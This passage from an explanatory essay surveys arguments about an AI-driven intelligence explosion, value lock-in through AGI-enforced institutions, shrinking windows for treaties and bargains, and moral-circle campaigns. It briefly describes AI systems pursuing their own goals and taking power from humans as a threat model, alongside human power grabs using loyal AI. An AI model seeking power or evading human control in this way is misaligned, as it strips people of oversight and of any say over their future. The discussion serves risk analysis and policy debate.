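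In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the loop a roughly even chance of accelerating. Chan and colleagues rely on a newer study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to A^0.39, where A now stands for software quality. Doubling A raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

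If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r does not fall, and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing capacity for experiments, slows progress. The estimates of r are very rough. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, where the loop would fade. An average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. Computing capacity grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. But the estimates also leave out most improvements that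 developers make after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

The loop's potential gains also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulated the process with many values for the unknowns. They estimated about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Davidson later agreed that it was fair to criticise their range for the physical limits as much too narrow, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions. In a 2026 paper, summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, he concludes that shortages of training data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

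The loop already exists in a weak form. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it could keep accelerating AI progress without more people or computers. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and calculate that for that to happen, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since companies began using AI agents for coding is about 9%. They think this figure has been rising and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

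In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord considers how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. He describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI keeps doubling the speed of computers, and therefore its own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and at the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite. Speed becomes infinite only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. If no cycle could take less than three months, speed would eventually double every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at 16-fold a year.

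Ord thinks there is probably a limit to how fast AI can improve, since training a model or running an experiment takes some minimum time. He expects progress to accelerate from human speed to machine speed, continue at that rate for a while, and then level off. He does not find this reassuring, because even if AI only made AI research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers.

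### What does not speed up

If AI brought a century of technology in a decade, people would still think, talk and learn at their present speed, so they would be less prepared for each change. They would be no worse prepared if every process, including their own thinking, ran ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 took place on their actual dates, but that everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

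They also compress the events of the century into the ten years after 1925. The first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and have an atomic bomb ready to test about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believes that war has begun, has less than an hour to talk the captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

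The real Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had only twenty-four hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Institutions also have fixed schedules that faster research would not shorten. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one reason may have been a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

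Faster technological progress can shorten the window for reducing risks. Suppose a dangerous technology is 30 years away at the present pace, and a treaty to control it would take five years to negotiate. Diplomats can wait 25 years before they start. If technology advances ten times faster but diplomacy does not, the dangerous technology would arrive in three years, and even negotiations started today would finish two years too late.

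AI would also speed up some of the response. It could help design vaccines as well as viruses, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace because both are largely digital. Very capable AI advisers might also help leaders make better decisions, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain a limit. So the time needed to develop a safeguard and put it in place would fall most where the work is mainly research, and least where it depends on many people agreeing.

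Several such problems could come within the same few years. AI systems might pursue their own goals and try to take power from humans, and whoever controls the most advanced systems might use them to seize power. New weapons could include engineered pathogens, drone swarms and devices built with nanotechnology. Governments would have to decide what rights, if any, to give digital minds, and who may claim resources in space. AI could make public debate better informed or badly distort it, and competition could push countries and companies into choices they would not otherwise make. Some groups might use the new technology to make their own values permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots to start building factories and more robots, which would expand industry very quickly and create further problems.

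They add a category for dangers nobody has thought of yet. In the compressed century, someone making plans in late 1925 would have had little more than a year to prepare for the atomic bomb, and for the first several months of that time nobody would have known that fission was possible.

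## How values and institutions could become permanent within decades

Many rulers have wanted their values to last for ever, but none had the means to ensure it. A technology explosion might provide those means and so make lock-in possible. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of civilisation as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. These actors could have ended up with many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

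Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition. So does space settlement in which independent groups leave in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them all again. Ord had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming "almost impossible to change", but that definition doesn't specify for whom change is impossible. This is hard to answer if someone designed a society's members to dislike the change. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a rash decision to fix one person's opinions the same way as the settled views of a society that has thought for a very long time.

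MacAskill considers this the best definition available but finds the term "lock-in" misleading. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he writes that it suggests a state nobody can leave, while some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change society at any time but never want to. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the far future to be. For example, either the United States or China might come to dominate the world after building superintelligence. Even if the dominant country's system of government kept changing for thousands of years, the outcome would be path-dependent if one country's dominance led to a better future than the other's.

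### An AGI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill thinks history could settle into a lasting state despite its past upheavals. He compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. He thinks a handful of forces have kept societies changing, and that AGI and the technologies it leads to could remove most of them.

One such force is that rulers depend on other people, who reinterpret their instructions or stop obeying them. Suppose a single power dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts that AGI in charge of the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network,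 in many places. The working systems may change as they learn over the years, so it loads the original and has it check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Finnveden and colleagues examine whether a goal could survive for millions of years. Storing the goal is the easier part. If a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of an error to 0.03%, and five copies reduce it to 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so an institution would have to spread them across the world to keep a single earthquake or meteor from destroying them all.

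Keeping the goal intact while the AI learns is harder. Error correction guards against faulty processing, but an AI's values might also shift when it correctly processes new facts and arguments, as people's values do. For an important decision, the institution could start several unchanged copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them discuss the answer. It could reset routine systems to a tested state at frequent intervals. Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors that have learned less and so had less chance to drift. If some argument kept turning the AIs against the constitution, a cautious institution could forbid anyone to pursue it, and in the extreme case stop philosophy or all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, though they cannot rule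 out every source.

All this assumes that people can give an AGI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The three researchers argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of that problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban faster rivals. If nobody solves even the easier version, they expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world, which would also leave humans with little control over the future.

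Loyal machines would also protect a regime against coups, many of which succeed because soldiers or security forces join in or stand aside. A regime could even assign an AI to watch each citizen. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant regime would need so much surveillance. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

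Lock-in of this kind could happen without a world government. Two countries could agree that all their military and police AIs will uphold a treaty, provided each can inspect the other's systems well enough to verify compliance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that one country could bind itself alone, for instance by irrevocably committing to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even at great cost.

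### Rulers who stay and successors who agree

When rulers die, their successors often have different goals. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medical advances that ended ageing might have a similar effect.

The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Not aging would matter much more to a ruler who already had loyal AI and no strong enemies.

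Values also change because children don't just copy their parents. After AGI, most new minds will probably be AIs, and whoever builds them will choose their preferences. Parents may eventually be able to do the same for their biological children. MacAskill expects that a future dictatorship would design its subjects to sincerely support it, so it would need no secret police. Values could also stop changing in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and people with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that gives its successors its own moral views could end that progress.

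People who live for a very long time might still change their minds. Strong self-modification, the ability to choose one's own beliefs and preferences precisely, would let them prevent that. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to all future evidence, and a party loyalist could prove his devotion by making it irrevocable. Social pressure might lead ordinary people to make permanent whatever views were respectable at the time. Some preferences would also be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep having that wish.

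### Fewer shocks

New technology has often changed what people value. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would stop at technological maturity, the point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could. Nobody knows how far away that is, and even a century of progress in a decade might leave much undiscovered. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could make itself permanent before then. If one coalition already dominated the world and had as many loyal AIs as it wanted, a new invention would be unlikely to favor a powerless group's values enough for that group to take over.

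Advanced technology would also make natural disasters less disruptive. Ord estimates the existential risk from them at about one in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for years. A civilisation of AIs could keep running on nuclear power until sunlight returned.

Foreign rivals have been a more serious threat to regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. Other countries can also unsettle a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government, or one country far stronger than the rest, would remove this source of change.

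A global dictator might give up power or come to think differently, so his rise would not settle the future at once. MacAskill thinks this is less likely than in an open society, because nobody could make a dictator defend his moral views. MacAskill also thinks the people most likely to gain such power are more sadistic and psychopathic than average. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, a dictator who expected moral arguments to change his aims could make sure he never heard them.

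Several powers could also coexist permanently if none could conquer another, a condition called defence-dominance. On Earth this has always been temporary, as castles and trenches favoured the defender only until attackers found a way past them. In space it might last because of the distances. An attacker ten light years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and anything it sends takes at least ten more years to arrive. Defenders could also surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain. Whoever first settled a star system might therefore keep it indefinitely, and allocating star systems by "finders keepers" or by auction would make a temporary lead in power or wealth permanent. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, because the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours would probably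 be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Even with an advantage over invaders, settlers could still be destroyed in other ways. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists dangers that could destroy a whole galaxy's civilisation, including self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. He thinks that if many independent groups could each trigger such a disaster, one of them almost inevitably would, unless a very effective government covered them all. He therefore thinks a permanent balance of power among star systems would probably end in extinction.

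### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime that wants to last for ever doesn't need all this technology at the start. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to make the next 20 secure, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. (The phrase adapts "longevity escape velocity", the idea that medicine might extend people's lives faster than they age.)

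Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one term to the next. The table compares three imaginary regimes, each with a 10% chance of losing power in its first ten years.

| How the risk develops | Chance of still ruling after about 1,000 years | After about a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every ten-year term | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 10% per term, but each term is twice as long as the last | about 50% | about 6% |
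| Each term is twice as long as the last and carries half the risk | 81% | 81% |

The third regime's initial hold on power is no stronger than that of the other two, but if it survives its first few decades, it will almost certainly never fall.

Finnveden and colleagues add that a gradual start makes lock-in easier because leaders can spread the effort over time, begin before the technology for complete stability exists, and put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. A group might first secure its own position, later lock in some laws, and settle on its final values only after centuries of reflection.

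The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build a permanent institution. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, since AGI could be only years or decades away. He thinks the American Founding Fathers may even have achieved something like it without knowing. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive for more than two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligence first and bases AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the very long run in a way they would have liked.

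### Whether the effects would wash out

The usual objection to this argument is that the effects of our actions fade. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermism may apply to fewer decisions than its supporters suppose. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: The scope of longtermism* describes some of his evidence. Half a century after the bombing of cities in Japan and Vietnam, researchers could no longer detect any effect on population size, poverty rates or consumption patterns. Researchers have established few examples of long-lasting effects, and some of those have other possible explanations.

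This is good evidence about a world in which people die, children disagree with their parents and countries compete, but much weaker evidence about a world without those things. However, the reply depends on the new mechanisms working, and they have no track record.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023) that nobody can be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. Suppose humanity locks in good values and then has a 1% chance of losing them every million years. The chance that they last a billion years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. For them to have an even chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below 0.07% per million years.

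The calculation is correct, but it assumes a constant risk. Defenders of the lock-in argument expect the risk to fall as an institution improves its defences, as in the table's last row. They can explain why it might fall, but no institution has lasted even 10,000 years, so nobody can measure how far it would fall over a million. Permanence also wouldn't resolve another of Schwitzgebel's doubts, about whether we can tell good effects from bad ones so far ahead.

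Some longtermists accept that most effects of our actions fade over time but make an exception for extinction. MacAskill argues that this position is unstable. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth ended, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space. On those figures, only about a quarter of the cases in which humans go extinct leave this region empty for good. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as we are should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less.

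MacAskill makes a similar point about AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. A longtermist who wants to prevent this has already judged that one lasting civilisation would be better than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but rule out comparing, say, American and Chinese dominance. This is a good reply to longtermists who work on AI risk, but it doesn't answer Schwitzgebel, who also doubts that we can know whether preventing extinction would improve the world a billion years from now.

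### Takeover or competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson says he thinks MacAskill confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. One is a takeover, in which an immortal power with stable values suppresses all others. The other is competition among many evolving groups, which continues until the fittest values become the most common. Nobody chooses the result of this competition, so it could fix values without giving any ruler control over them.

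Hanson doubts that immortality makes a takeover likely or keeps values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change all the time. Software is also immortal, and it "consistently rots". He finds it easy to imagine immortals competing without one of them taking over. He thinks only one scenario comes close to what MacAskill's argument requires, in which a single AI improves so quickly that it overpowers everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to face aliens in roughly a billion years.

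*AGI and Lock-in* appeared a year later and answers part of this. It argues that values could stay stable because AI systems can be stored in their original form, reset and supervised. An ordinary firm has no equivalent, since it cannot bring back its founder to ask whether the current board has strayed from the original aims. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens might end a lock-in, but they expect no contact for billions of years, so bad values could still do harm for a very long time.

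Their argument is weaker on how an institution would take over, because it assumes one that already dominates the world. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), concedes that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove, but he gives some reasons it might still end. Whoever first automated research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be too hard to attack.

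Karnofsky also argues that continued competition would not leave the future open. If digital beings had to compete for resources indefinitely, the hardest-working and most aggressive would probably fill most of the galaxy, regardless of what anyone had wanted. He contrasts this with a world where governments make whatever they like permanent, and with a dynamic one where people have deliberately preserved diversity and change. If events this century decide which of the three we get, he thinks the century is exceptionally important, even if nothing becomes permanent.

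If this reply is right, the window may still close, but it is harder to say what people should do about it. MacAskill favours enough global coordination to restrain competition between values and leave time for moral debate. Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to do this could itself make values permanent, and probably sooner than competition would. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates such a trade-off with a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but whose authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for ever. The government would therefore lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it could be.

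### Feasible, likely and soon

Finnveden and colleagues say they are mostly arguing about what is feasible. They are most confident that values could be stored and that a dominant institution could defend itself, and less sure that AI systems would carry out the values faithfully. They think it is especially feasible for a society to last millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new ideas altogether. They also think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfered.

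They do not claim that anyone will build such a society. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution whose goals its creators could never change. Most people might also reach similar moral views after enough reflection, and then it would matter less who held power first.

One reply is that the risk of lock-in recurs every year, and a society that fixes its values even once may never get to choose again. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would be 63% over a thousand years but only about 7% by the end of this century, so the argument supports expecting lock-in eventually rather than soon. Karnofsky suggests that the argument could still apply to this century if digital people ran much faster than humans and fitted a great deal of history into a few calendar years.

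MacAskill gives more specific reasons to expect lock-in soon. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into dominance. The resulting turmoil would give leaders a strong reason to secure their power for a while, even if only to control dangers such as widely available bioweapons. Longer lives would make keeping power more rewarding, even for people with no ideology to defend.

He cites past purges as evidence that people would try to make their values permanent. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone in England to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. The example shows that rulers wanted to entrench their values, but also how quickly such efforts used to fail. Less brutal motives could have the same effect, since many people would like a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation, or permanent protection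 for basic human rights.

Values might even become fixed without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. Under some conditions, users' values converge on a consensus that is worse than necessary for most or all groups. The feedback also slows further change, and lock-in may be harder to escape than if it affected only individuals. The result is theoretical and does not include an estimate of how often these conditions occur in the real world.

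Taking these considerations together, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so he is estimating how far events by 2100 will settle how well the future goes. The figure could represent a one-in-three chance that everything becomes fixed, with nothing fixed otherwise, or certainty that about a third of what matters becomes fixed. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, so events such as a concentration of power or the division of outer space would remove more than a sixth of the total variance.

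He based the estimate on judgement rather than a model, and much of it depends on when AGI arrives. In August 2025, he cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. Finnveden and colleagues expect that, after AGI arrives, developing AI with the right stabilising properties could take more time, and someone would then have to gain enough power to use it. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the more modest claim that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

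Karnofsky called his discussion of lock-in underdeveloped and said he was far from confident in it. He thought most of his case for the importance of this century would hold without it. If advanced AI replaces humans as the main force in world events, this century would still be the last chance to influence how that happens, even if billions of years of unpredictable change followed.

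## Why the chance to act may end before the danger arrives

A safeguard can become impossible to put in place long before anyone needs it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways this could happen. Governments may set lasting precedents for a technology while it is still minor. Some measures take so long that people have to start them years ahead. And rivals who would agree to share power before they know who will win may refuse once one of them has won.

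### Rules that outlast their makers

The Outer Space Treaty, in force and effectively unchanged since 1967, bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon or any other celestial body. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, and they thought governments would soon have to decide who may mine asteroids. Those decisions could become the model for dividing up star systems, and whoever reaches a star system first might hold it permanently.

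They suggest that any new treaty include a clause requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. Hardly anyone in space law is concerned with such missions, so the clause might pass without opposition. It would be much harder to pass once a country or company had probes ready to launch.

Norms for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are at a similar stage. The rules countries adopt now could affect how large their drone armies become. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists believe armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though armies have not yet deployed them widely. Activists want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

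The Outer Space Treaty's long life is weak evidence that today's norms would survive an intelligence explosion, because it is a single case and nobody has had much to gain by breaking it. Early rules can also preserve mistakes and omissions. Lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty lets a company own the minerals it mines from an asteroid. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making some rules temporary or conditional. For example, a limit on claiming resources in space could take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's, or when an intelligence explosion has begun.

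### Treaties, elections and strikes

Countries first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in 2013. In November 2026, they extended the talks for two more years and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook but did not get enough support. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of the seven.

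By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about a hundredfold during the two extra years of talks.

Diplomats are not always this slow. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted their drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and the UN General Assembly approved an agreed text that December. The two countries had settled many of the principles three years earlier, but this was still fast for two enemies racing to the Moon. The weapons talks have taken longer partly because they come under a convention with 128 member countries that decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News reports that activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

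In 1996, countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines got round the consensus rule by negotiating outside the same convention, and they had a treaty ready to sign in about 14 months. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The 13 years spent on autonomous weapons are therefore better evidence of how long powerful countries can delay rules they don't want than of how long it takes to write a treaty. A safeguard for advanced AI would probably need those same countries to take part.

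Replacing leaders also takes time. Political terms usually last years, as do many chief executives' tenures, and finding a successor can take months or longer. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a whole coding staff is mid-2028, a few months before the next US presidential election. If he is right, Americans have already chosen the president who will be in office when takeoff begins. That president's decisions will depend partly on what he and his officials already know, because they may not have time to learn the background once events speed up.

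Officials could also lose time arguing about whether an intelligence explosion has started, since each advance may look modest on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

AI researchers may lose their influence early. AI companies need them now, so they could form what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. Once AI has automated their research, a strike would stop very little. That automation is already under way at Anthropic. The same automation also brings the danger closer, and researchers would lose this leverage before the danger arrived.

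### Bargaining before anyone has won

Neither the United States nor China knows which of them will develop superintelligence first. This puts them behind a partial "veil of ignorance", the philosophical term for choosing rules without knowing what position you will hold under them. Each could promise that if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want such a deal, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources after superintelligence is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything. The first fifth would be enough to keep its people safe and make them extremely rich, and the other four fifths would add less. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share.

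A simple model can show how the chance to strike a bargain disappears. Suppose two rival countries each value a share x of the future at √x, so that each additional slice is worth less than the last. If one country has a chance p of winning everything and the other wins otherwise, the first should accept any guaranteed share larger than p², and the second any share larger than (1 − p)². They can bargain over the remainder, 2p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as either country becomes certain to win.

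| Chance that the leading country wins | Smallest guaranteed share it would accept | Smallest share its rival would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The room for a deal shrinks as the result becomes easier to predict, and most of it may be gone before anyone has superintelligence. The square root is only an illustration. A government that cared only about total dominance would refuse to bargain at any stage.

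Overconfidence can also prevent a deal, even while neither country knows who will win. If each thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each will demand more than 56% of the future, and no division can satisfy both.

Enforcement is a more serious problem, because a country with superintelligence could break its promise and nobody would be able to punish it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such commitments credible would be very hard, though they think AI could help, for instance by running treaty-enforcing systems that both sides can inspect. But if these systems become available only when the likely winner is obvious, the leading country will no longer want the treaty. A deal therefore depends on developing ways to verify promises while the race is still close.

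The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose limits on that power and more means to do so.

### How fast people change their minds

Opponents of the British slave trade founded a committee in London in May 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, 46 years after the campaign began. Many of the people the act freed still had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

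American opinion on same-sex marriage moved much faster. When Gallup first asked about it in 1996, 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise such marriages. By 2015, the year the Supreme Court legalised them nationwide, support had reached 60%, a gain of about 1.7 percentage points a year. At that rate, a cause with 30% support would take almost twelve years to reach 50%. To get there in five years, support would have to grow more than twice as fast as it did in one of the quickest shifts on record.

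Even this comparison is too favourable. Gay rights campaigners had been working for decades before Gallup asked its question, and both campaigns succeeded, while many others failed or are still going. Support can also fall, as it did in Gallup's polling from 71% in 2023 to 68% in 2025.

### Who counts when values settle

A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. The idea comes from Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*, which describes moral concern spreading outwards from family and tribe. Some longtermists want to widen the circle to include farmed and wild animals, and digital minds if any turn out to be conscious. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute to study how such changes happen, thinks this work is urgent because values could become locked in.

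Suppose support for protecting some group is rising by one percentage point a year and will eventually level off at 80%. A campaign that adds five points today makes support reach each later level five years sooner. If values stay free to change, support reaches 80% either way, and the campaign then makes no further difference. If values become fixed in 2040, support stays five points higher than it would otherwise have been for as long as the lock-in lasts. People who expect an early lock-in therefore care a great deal about how widely moral concern extends at that moment, even if it has been widening for centuries.

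This argument holds only if the gains last until values settle, and they may not. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* points out that circles also narrow. In many regions, people care less about their ancestors than earlier generations did. Concern for one group may not extend to another, so a campaign for chickens might do nothing for digital minds. A campaign could even do harm if people's concern rests on a mistake. Someone who believes that any life is better than none might respond to a campaign for farm animals by wanting more of them farmed.

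The gains might also have come anyway. If cultivated meat became cheap enough, factory farming could end without anyone changing their moral views, and an earlier campaign against it would have made no lasting difference. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, thinks this is plausible for farmed animals. But people do not breed wild animals for profit, so cheap cultivated meat would not relieve their suffering.

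In March 2026, he estimated a 30% chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans. He expects an AI aligned with human values to share the average person's values, which currently permit a great deal of animal suffering. If those values were locked in, the suffering could continue on a much larger scale. His pessimism also comes partly from setting a higher standard for animals than for humans. Animals' good experiences would have to outweigh their bad ones, and the balance would have to be clearly better than it is today, while humans would only have to be no worse off than they are now.

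He wrote the estimate for EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, which asked people to vote on whether AGI that goes well for humans will go well for animals. One participant in the *AGI and animals discussion thread* saw a slight majority for "disagree" and a lot of uncertainty. Another voted for complete disagreement but didn't believe the opposite claim either, because they thought such judgements probably do no better than chance.

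*The future will be weirder than that* argues that activists often assume political forces such as the farm lobby will work after AGI much as they do today, even though nobody can yet describe a world after AGI in which current law still applies. If that is right, a law or corporate pledge won today may have no effect after AGI, and the case for widening the moral circle rests on changing values themselves.

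It also matters whose values change. As *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* argues, attitudes affect the far future only through the people or machines that make the decisions. These could be ordinary voters, a small elite or AI systems. If voters decide, campaigners have to change public opinion, which has usually taken decades. If an elite or AI systems decide, campaigners might have to influence far fewer decision-makers.

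### Writing values for AI systems

Some AI companies already publish documents describing how their systems should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that getting these documents right, and training AI to follow them, is among the most valuable work anyone can do now. They compare the companies to an employer hiring the future workforce for all of humanity. By "character" they mean stable tendencies, such as honesty or obedience, that shape how an AI acts when a situation is ambiguous or its instructions conflict.

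In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that only a few people are primarily responsible for the personality of each leading company's AI. Persuading them could take much less time than persuading a country. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare to Claude's constitution.

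MacAskill and Davidson illustrate the stakes with decisions that individuals made under pressure. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received an alert that American missiles were on their way, judged it a false alarm and did not report it. In 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. AI systems may eventually hold posts like these. If a general tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone, the result could depend on whether its developers trained it to refuse.

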